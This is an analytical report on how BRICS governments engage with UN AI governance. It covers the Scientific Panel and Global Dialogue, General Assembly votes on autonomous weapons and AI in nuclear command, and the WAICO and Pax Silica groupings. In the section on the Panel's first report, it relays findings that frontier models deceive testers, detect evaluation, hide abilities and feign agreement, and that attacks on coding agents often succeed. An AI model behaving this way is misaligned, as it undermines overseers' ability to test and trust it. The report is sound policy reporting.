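The American and Chinese texts overlap despite their sponsors' rivalry. Both support help for developing countries, call for safe and trustworthy systems, and cover only non-military AI. Neither mentions extinction or loss of control.

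Both resolutions passed without a vote. Any delegation could have forced one, so no government disliked either text enough to do that. But the record does not show which governments wanted the resolutions and which only tolerated them. Co-sponsoring is a slightly better sign of support, though it takes little more than a signature.

### What the Group of 77 obtained in 2025

In September 2024, world leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the details. Most developing countries negotiated through the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 states that includes every BRICS member except Russia.

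The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, said it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to a UN press release. He added that nobody should mistake this for a compromise on the group's core priorities of capacity-building and a real part in decisions on AI.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) suggests where the group had to be flexible. The left column below combines Iraq's speech with the demands in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered the following February.

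| What the group wanted | What resolution 79/325 provides |
|---|---|
| Full participation of developing countries | Geographic balance on the Panel, at most two members per nationality, and one co-chair from a developing country for both the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Capacity-building | A topic for the Dialogue, and encouragement to UN agencies |
| Affordable financing | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations, for example for travel |
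| Technology transfer and access to data | No commitment, though the Dialogue may discuss open data and open models |
| National sovereignty as a principle | No mention |

The group got much of what it wanted on seats, where richer countries had little to give up, but little of what it wanted on money and technology. Some of its demands may never have reached a draft, so their absence from the final text does not prove that negotiators cut them.

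The Assembly also gave the new bodies limited powers. The Panel's 40 members review existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They cannot order a developer to hand over a model for testing. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary that no government has to follow.

Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI. The resolution does not explain this limit, but the UN already discusses weapons in separate forums. The limit also probably made consensus easier, as it had for BRICS leaders in Rio a month earlier. The Panel can therefore assess evidence that an AI agent ignored orders in a company's laboratory, but not evidence that a system that selects targets did so. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, opening the first Dialogue in July 2026, said that AI "does not respect that line",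 according to the transcript of the UN's *Setting the Scene* session.

### How BRICS members voted in February 2026

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass without forcing a vote. At the same meeting, it showed it was willing to stand alone by forcing a vote on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and casting the only vote against. Six months later, it also forced a vote on AI.

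On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to a UN press release. The other 72 members did not vote. Some may have been absent, and others may have lost their vote over unpaid UN dues.

China and Russia voted for the appointments, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The UN's press release names every state that opposed the appointments or abstained, but not the 117 that supported them. It does not name Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia or the UAE, so each of them either voted yes or did not vote. Iran almost certainly voted yes, because its delegate spoke at the meeting in favour of impartial scientific guidance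 for developing countries.

A government's vote on the list of Panel nominees is weak evidence of its view of AI. Ukraine abstained, but its delegate supported the Panel. He objected to the Russian nominee, who he said had a management role at a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there was a vote at all.

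The vote is good evidence that China and Russia accept a UN body that studies AI risks, but much weaker evidence that they share its concerns. China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the UN's account of the speech does not mention catastrophic risk.

### The Panel's members

The Panel includes two Chinese and two American experts, the maximum allowed per nationality, according to Newsday. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* also lists members from Iran, Russia, South Africa and the UAE, and UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* reports one from India. At least six BRICS countries therefore have a national on the Panel. Nigeria, Senegal, Uganda, Pakistan, Mexico and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each.

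The Panel has a broader membership than the group of advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which has nobody from Russia, South Africa or Iran. Yoshua Bengio, who leads that report, co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members elected them at the Panel's first meeting on 3 March 2026, according to the South Centre.

Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so an Iranian expert's agreement to a finding does not commit Iran's government. It may still make Iranian officials more receptive to the finding, since they cannot easily dismiss the report as the work of Western scientists alone.

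On 19 June, before the Panel's first report came out, the Indian ambassador agreed that AI's risks deserve "careful and rigorous examination" but said they should not become the Panel's sole focus (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The ambassador asked the members to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI, to keep strictly to their mandate and to avoid prescribing policy. India clearly did not want the Panel to produce a second International AI Safety Report.

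### What the first report says about extreme risk

The Panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, after about six weeks of writing. The report's main warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

Bengio told the delegates that nobody knows a technical way to guarantee that an AI system will follow human instructions, norms or laws, and that this problem grows as systems become more powerful. He said tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people, recognise when someone is testing them, hide their abilities and pretend to agree with the tester. These behaviours make tests of the models less reliable.

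The working group on security called alignment, or making AI behave as people intend, an unsolved problem and listed loss of control as one way it can fail. The group's speaker, Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who led the committee behind India's voluntary AI guidelines, cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents already in use succeeded up to 84% of the time. The working group on the science of AI complained that safety checks depend on what developers choose to reveal, because independent auditing standards are lacking.

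Neither co-chair mentioned human extinction in their speeches. Bengio called the current path "seriously dangerous" but gave this as his own opinion. The members had to agree on the report's findings, and Ressa said the most contested ones needed the most evidence. She described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". As with the International AI Safety Report, no government can block a finding, but the Panel's report still leaves out dangers that some members take seriously but cannot yet prove to the rest.

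Several findings connect frontier safety with the Global South's own concerns. Ravindran said that a shortage of local data makes it especially hard to predict how models will fail in developing countries, which also depend heavily on foreign software. Ressa gave an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry needs people who can test a model to detect either a mistranslation like this or a loss of control. Ressa told the ministers that most countries cannot yet test or audit these systems.

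The report also covers the benefits India had asked about, including an AI-assisted programme that screened more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel's mandate bars it from making policy recommendations, so it left the response to governments.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue followed on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. For many of these countries, this was a rare chance to take part in international talks on AI governance. A speaker at one of the UN sessions noted that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are outside the main talks.

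Guterres made the most direct request on frontier AI, asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. A baseline might, for example, bar companies from releasing an agent until independent testers have confirmed that operators can shut it down. He also called for a pledge on child safety, for humans to make the decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and for a ban on weapons that kill without human control.

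Governments agreed more on access to AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a comparison of the delegations' statements by three legal scholars, identifies universal access as the only recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. It finds very little in the statements about which forum should stop AI development from endangering peace or security.

The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, which raised human rights in its own name, also delivered that joint statement on behalf of more than 130 governments. A joint statement could likewise omit loss of control even if some members were concerned about it, so the group's silence on a danger is poor evidence that its members are indifferent to it.

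China's position in Geneva was close to the group's. Ambassador Jia Guide said in July that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that the focus should be on capacity-building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. That definition is convenient for an AI exporter under American pressure, but it may also appeal to a government that just wants the cheapest good model.

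The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released their summary on 8 September. They saw governments converging in four areas, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine who can benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
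- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring everyone together.

The co-chairs' list includes child protection, one of Guterres's priorities, but not common baselines for frontier systems. Most governments already have child protection laws and officials who enforce them, but few have anyone who could write a test for a frontier model. Governments would also find it embarrassing to oppose child safety, while a rule on frontier models would affect the strategic plans of the United States and China. The list is the co-chairs' own reading of the meeting, and they would not have included a subject on which only some delegations agreed.

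### Plainer warnings in the Security Council

Some governments have been more direct in the Security Council, where each speaks for itself. At the Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun said that people must remain able to press the pause button at critical moments, and that risks beyond human control must not arise. Mozambique's ambassador said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use.

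Mozambique's statement is unusual because it set a condition for a treaty, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. The Scientific Panel, founded two years later, could judge the evidence. Its finding that control of AI is an unsolved problem is relevant but does not settle whether the condition has been met. Mozambique is not known to have called for treaty talks since then.

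### The American rejection

Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The American delegate who forced the February vote called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. AP (2026) reported that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

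The Panel is not allowed even to recommend policies, so the charge of regulation does not fit it. The charge fits Guterres's call for frontier baselines better, and an American official could reasonably suspect that a discussion forum will later try to set rules. In response to the objection about the UN's mandate, General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock said in Geneva that the UN Charter commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems.

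The Group of 77 and China asked for full inclusion in AI governance while the United States was still going along with the consensus, so American opposition did not create the Global South's support for the UN track. That opposition probably makes it easier for China to present itself as the UN's defender. It also gives governments that want American chips a reason to stay quiet. So far it has not led the UAE or Saudi Arabia to vote against the Panel or abstain, although both need American export licences.

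The larger effect may be that support for the UN is now weaker evidence of where a government stands on frontier AI safety. A government that backs UN work on frontier AI now knows that the country with the leading developers is likely to resist any resulting rule. It can therefore support common baselines without expecting to enforce them, and it gains a seat, possible funding and good relations with most of the Assembly. Guterres has called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, but the funding is still uncertain.

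The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs, ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, took up their role in October, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Governments will have more to do at this Dialogue, because resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs to hold negotiations between them on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the participation of every country as both the Dialogue's greatest strength and its main difficulty, because it gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum.

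BRICS members could use these talks to put frontier safety on the UN's agenda. South Africa could propose the incident reports that President Ramaphosa described in New Delhi, and China could propose the common norms for catastrophic risk that its standards committee wants to study. The results will inform the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact during the session that begins in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

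## Votes on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command

The General Assembly adopted its two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, but it has voted on every text about AI in weapons. Among BRICS members, Russia voted against all of these texts between 2023 and 2025, while Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and South Africa opposed none. The other five members' votes varied by subject or year. BRICS leaders left military AI out of their Rio statement, so the UN votes are the best public evidence of each member's position on it.

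### Six resolutions in three years

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. An example is a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software recognises as a tank. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on such weapons in December 2023 and has passed a new one every year since, but none of them imposes a ban. In 2023 the Assembly asked Secretary-General Guterres to collect governments' views. A year later it arranged talks in New York, which included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 it called on the members of a weapons convention in Geneva to complete the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations".

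States vote on every draft twice, first in the Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, and then in the full Assembly. In the full Assembly, support for the resolution on autonomous weapons rose from 152 states in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024). This rise does not mean that more governments had been persuaded, because 164 states had already voted in favour in the committee in 2023, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The committee figure fell to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, then rose to 163 in the latest vote, in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Much of the variation comes from which states are present to vote. In 2024, for example, Botswana, Eswatini and Grenada were among five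 states that voted yes only in the full Assembly.

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which covers uses from logistics to choosing targets. The Assembly first adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The 2025 version, which provided for informal exchanges in Geneva, passed by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Dutch delegate who introduced the draft said that the sponsors did not presume a "fixed endpoint", according to a UN transcript. A government could therefore support the resolution without agreeing to any future rule.

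In October 2025, Mexico proposed the newest text, on AI in nuclear command and control. It was much more divisive, passing by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The table shows how BRICS members voted. The first three columns cover votes in the full Assembly, and the last two cover votes in the committee. The committee's country lists appear in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). "Yes or absent" means that a state neither voted no nor abstained.

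| BRICS member | Autonomous weapons 2023 | Autonomous weapons 2024 | Autonomous weapons 2025 | Military AI 2025 | Nuclear command 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes | Abstained |
| Iran, Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
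| UAE | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | No vote recorded | Yes |
| Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, South Africa | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes |
| All UN members (yes–no–abstained) | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | 163–5–5 | 115–8–44 |

The committee recorded no vote by the UAE on the military AI draft. This probably means little, because it also recorded none by Bolivia, a BRICS partner that co-sponsored the draft.

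States can also vote for a resolution despite having reservations about parts of it. The committee voted separately on many paragraphs of the military AI draft before voting on the whole text. Ethiopia abstained on at least four paragraphs and India on one, but both then voted for the whole text. China also voted for it. Iran voted against three paragraphs and abstained on the whole text.

### Why Russia and India resisted

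Russia's main public argument is about where states should discuss autonomous weapons. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023*, Russia's delegate said in 2023 that the resolution would undermine the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Members of that convention have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade.

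Russia can block any result by itself in the Geneva convention, which works by consensus, but other states can outvote it in the General Assembly. Russia also says that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It is fighting a war in Ukraine in which both sides are making their drones more autonomous, and a new treaty could restrict weapons that its army wants to use now.

India voted no in 2023 for similar reasons. Its diplomats argued that Geneva was the right forum, that a parallel process would duplicate the work there, and that a binding agreement would be premature. India has border disputes with China and Pakistan, both of which are developing military AI, so it has reason to avoid a promise they might not keep.

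India abstained in 2024 and most likely voted yes in 2025, when it was listed as neither opposing nor abstaining. Its delegation was evidently present, because it voted on military AI the same day the committee approved the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons. This doesn't necessarily mean that India now wants a treaty, since in 2025 the Assembly asked the Geneva group to finish its own work, which removed much of India's earlier objection.

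The United States moved in the opposite direction. It supported the military AI resolution in 2024 but voted against it in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Three months later, it made the same argument against the UN's Scientific Panel on civilian AI. Russia and the United States were therefore on the same side in these votes, though Russia objects mainly to the forum and the United States to international control of AI in general.

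### What China would ban

China has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. The ban would be narrow, however, because of how China defines these weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, its diplomats separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or controls it at any point while it carries out its task.
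- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expect.

China's ban would cover only weapons that meet all five conditions. A drone that hunts for radar stations on its own, attacks nothing else and has a recall button would fail at least two of them, so the ban would not cover it even if no person approved the strike. A swarm of drones running fixed software would also fall outside the ban because it does not learn. Armies have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks anything, so China would give up almost nothing it is likely to want.

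Critics of autonomous weapons usually want much wider rules than China does. They would ban systems that target people or have effects the user cannot predict, and require human control over the rest. China's abstentions fit its narrower position, because by abstaining it can say it supports a ban without endorsing a process that might produce a stricter one.

China's definition is still relevant to frontier AI safety, because a system that nobody can stop and that develops abilities its makers did not expect is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. Chinese diplomats described this danger in weapons two years before the country's cybersecurity standards committee described it in civilian AI. The diplomats treated it as a reason for a ban, while the committee has so far issued only guidance.

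### Demands for a treaty from Latin America and Africa

In February 2023, more than 30 countries took part in a conference on autonomous weapons that Costa Rica hosted for Latin American and Caribbean governments. In the Belén Communiqué, the participants called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Caribbean governments adopted a declaration with a similar aim that September, and West African states followed with a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

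These governments argue that if software chooses whom to kill, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful attack. They also say that leaving the choice to a machine offends human dignity, and that voluntary principles will not restrain an army at war. South African diplomats have argued in Geneva for meaningful human control over the use of force, and the African Group at the UN has long supported a treaty.

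Security is another reason. Most of these countries are unlikely to develop the most advanced autonomous weapons but could face cheap copies in the hands of neighbours, rebels or drug cartels. The sponsors of the 2025 resolution shared this worry, citing the spread of such weapons to "non-State actors", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Latin America and Africa also have experience of banning weapons they do not need. Each region has a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out, and South Africa dismantled its own small nuclear arsenal.

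Before the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, Brazil went beyond voting and joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that negotiations begin.

However, Brazil's support for binding limits depends on the weapon. In the committee session where it backed both texts on AI, it abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many small explosives. Brazil has manufactured and exported such weapons, and it is much easier for a government to accept a limit on something it neither makes nor plans to make. South Africa, which gave up its own stocks and joined the treaty, voted yes.

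### The Geneva talks after their deadline

Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The Geneva group had to report to a review conference that November, and for a while it seemed to be making progress. On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Without a common definition, each army could decide that its own weapons were exempt from a ban.

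*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, in a video message to the review conference, asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference instead ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Diplomats will keep working on a text, but the agreement does not commit them to making it binding, and the proposal that Brazil had co-sponsored failed.

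Activists mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but admitted that it could be seen positively or negatively. The disappointment seems more justified than the praise, since the talks will have lasted well over a decade by 2028 and any of the convention's 128 members could still block the result. But Russia, China and India did let the talks continue.

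Governments that want a treaty could now negotiate one outside the Geneva talks. States negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN after progress in the same convention stalled, and in 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons over the objections of every country that has them. A General Assembly majority could start similar negotiations on autonomous weapons. The treaty might be strict, but Russia, the United States and probably China would stay out, as they did with those three treaties. It could still discourage other countries from buying autonomous weapons.

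Moving the talks to New York would also include more BRICS members. Indonesia and Iran, for example, have long been outside the Geneva convention, but both have a full vote in the Assembly.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The resolution on nuclear command contains the plainest demand for human control in any of these texts. Until nuclear weapons are eliminated, the Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of the systems that command them, including those that use AI. The wording appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). An AI system might, for example, combine satellite and radar data to warn of incoming missiles. If the data were false or tampered with, a president with only minutes to decide might order a launch in response to a nonexistent attack. Klare reports that many experts, including former military officials,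 fear such a mistake.

Eight of the eleven BRICS members voted yes in committee, as did all ten partner countries except Belarus. Brazil and Indonesia co-sponsored the text. Russia voted no, and China and India abstained. These three are the only BRICS members with nuclear weapons.

The split in this vote had more to do with nuclear weapons than with AI. On the same day, the committee voted on preparations for a meeting about helping the victims of nuclear weapons and cleaning up the damage. That text did not concern AI, yet the BRICS members divided in the same way, with Russia against, China and India abstaining, and the other eight in favour. Nuclear-armed states tend to resist instructions about their arsenals from states that have none, whatever the subject.

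China's record supports this reading. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, China abstained on the resolution and the United States voted against it. France and Britain also voted no, although in 2022 they and the United States had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The Assembly's demand is broader than these promises because it also covers communications and other command systems, but the main disagreement is probably over who may make such demands.

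The yes votes of Iran and Saudi Arabia on the nuclear command resolution are also weak evidence that they care about human control of AI, because neither has a nuclear command system to change. Both abstained on the military AI and autonomous weapons resolutions, which concern weapons they could use.

### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are held outside the UN and bring together governments, companies and researchers. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023 and did not invite Russia. About 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a general call to use military AI responsibly.

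South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in September 2024, where 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" that included language on keeping people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. China and the United States did not sign. India is not known to have endorsed any of the three summits' texts.

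China has withdrawn from the REAIM texts, but in 2025 it supported the General Assembly resolution written by the Netherlands and South Korea, the first two REAIM hosts. Its UN votes make it less clear that the withdrawal reflects growing resistance to rules on military AI. China may prefer the UN to summits run by American allies. It may also have found the UN text easier to accept because it mostly arranges further discussion.

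Brazil and Indonesia co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI and then voted for it. Their support for a specific draft is better evidence of their position than signing a summit declaration would be.

### From weapons to frontier models

Russia's votes are the most informative for frontier AI. Russia has a large army and a direct interest in this field, and it has opposed even requests for discussion. A government that votes against discussing limits on its drones in the General Assembly is unlikely to let a UN body limit a model that its armed forces consider useful.

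The votes show that Brazil and South Africa accept, in principle, binding international limits on a dangerous technology, and that they think human control should be a legal duty. Brazil's abstention on cluster munitions is a reason to doubt that it would be as willing to accept limits on AI if it had a frontier developer of its own.

"Human control" also means different things in the two fields. In the weapons debate, it usually means that a commander decides whether to attack and is responsible for the result. In frontier AI safety, it means that people can correct or shut down a model that may be working against them. An army could strictly require an officer to approve every strike and still use a model that gave the officer misleading information. That requirement would satisfy many supporters of a weapons treaty but would not prevent loss of control.

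Votes on weapons are a poor guide to a government's views on civilian AI models. Saudi Arabia endorsed the Seoul ministers' warning about models that evade human oversight, but abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons seven months later. Brazil did not endorse the Seoul text, but it has helped lead the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

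## Membership of the China-led and US-led AI groups

Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Two others, India and the UAE, have joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing AI supply chains. Neither group can test a frontier model or stop its release, so membership mainly shows where a government hopes to get chips, models, investment and influence.

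### What WAICO may do

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article.

Under Article 2, WAICO has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to everyone, to increase cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access, and to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI.

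Under Article 3, WAICO is to match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, help with capacity-building, and coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage open-source development and support the UN's work on AI. Like the Rio statement, the agreement covers only civilian AI. None of the functions involves testing models, limiting their capabilities or inspecting developers.

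WAICO's Council can create working groups, and one could write shared safety tests, but developers could refuse to take them. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles. The functions he lists are about coordination, so a duty to admit inspectors would probably need a new agreement, which China would have to accept.

Safety is not an early priority for WAICO. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three areas of work: capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN.

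### How WAICO decides

The Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects its chairperson, taking fair geographical spread into account. Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve the application. The Council can also admit other states and organisations as observers.

Two-thirds of WAICO's members must be present for a decision. They first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could pass a proposal, which is fewer than half of all members. WAICO's written rules would therefore let the other members outvote China, which can block any text in BRICS.

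Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the UN's Universal Postal Union. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals if the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund an organisation that coordinates AI standards, and the Council would decide whether that was a conflict of interest. A member can leave with a year's notice.

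### Signatures and ratifications

According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Of the 37 signatories, 16 were in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

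The China-led group had 38 members by September, as The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported. The total was still 38 in November. Turkmenistan may be the newest member. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) names it as a founder, although it is missing from the August list.

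The table shows the position of the BRICS members.

| BRICS member | WAICO agreement | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | Signed 16 July 2026 | Not members |
| Iran | Signed 31 July 2026 | Not a member |
| India | Not signed | Joined February 2026 |
| UAE | Not signed | Joined January 2026 |
| Egypt, Saudi Arabia | Not on the August list | Not known to be members |

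Six of the ten BRICS partner countries have also signed the WAICO agreement: Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

Chinese officials call all 38 signatories founding members, but signing does not bind a state to a treaty that requires ratification. In most countries the parliament or cabinet has to approve the text first. China was the first signatory to do so, on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The WAICO agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it was not yet in force in early December unless two more governments had ratified it by then.

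The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but possibly with very few members. With three members, two could hold a meeting. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision, though only if the other member abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. He expects WAICO's future to be in doubt unless many more states ratify.

Brazil's or South Africa's signature is therefore better evidence of interest than of commitment. If their legislatures approve the agreement and fund the annual contributions, that will be much stronger evidence of commitment.

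### How Pax Silica works

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Its members want to reduce their dependence on adversaries for AI models, chips and critical minerals. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *Pax Silica*. By June the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

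Pax Silica rests on a non-binding declaration that needs no ratification. Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States also makes separate agreements with individual partners. This gives Washington far more control than a Council vote would. Entry also appears to depend on American approval. India was absent at the start and joined after the US ambassador announced in January that it would be invited.

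"Security" in Pax Silica mostly means keeping technology away from rivals. On 15 November 2026, ten participants, including India and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), they planned five working groups, covering innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain security, investment hubs and resilient infrastructure. Like the American chip terms in the Gulf, the declaration and the working groups do not involve testing whether a model is dangerous.

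In another American initiative, 35 governments signed a statement on AI opportunity in June 2026, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement has no legal force, but a signatory that later required government approval for new frontier models would have to explain the change to Washington.

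### What members hope to gain

WAICO's clearest attraction is training, although the training places Xi promised in Shanghai are also open to non-members. The matching service could also help small ministries. For example, if Zambia's agriculture ministry needed software to recognise crop diseases, WAICO could connect it with a supplier and perhaps with Kenyan officials who had already tried something similar.

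Countries do not need to join WAICO to use Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million in 2026 for Google's open models, according to The Next Web. Indian companies use Chinese open-weight models to save money, even though India has not joined. Membership would matter more if China stopped publishing its best models. In August 2026, China was considering restricting foreign access to some of them, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

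Pax Silica's main attraction is access to American technology and to joint investment. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, explains why this appeals to India. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in a middle category of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, and the Pax Silica declaration promises trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. India has an obvious interest in that access because it trains and runs its models on Nvidia and Google chips.

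The UAE's membership fits its existing chip agreements with the United States. The country also brings capital to the group. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment companies, is to invest in a Pax Silica fund alongside Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek.

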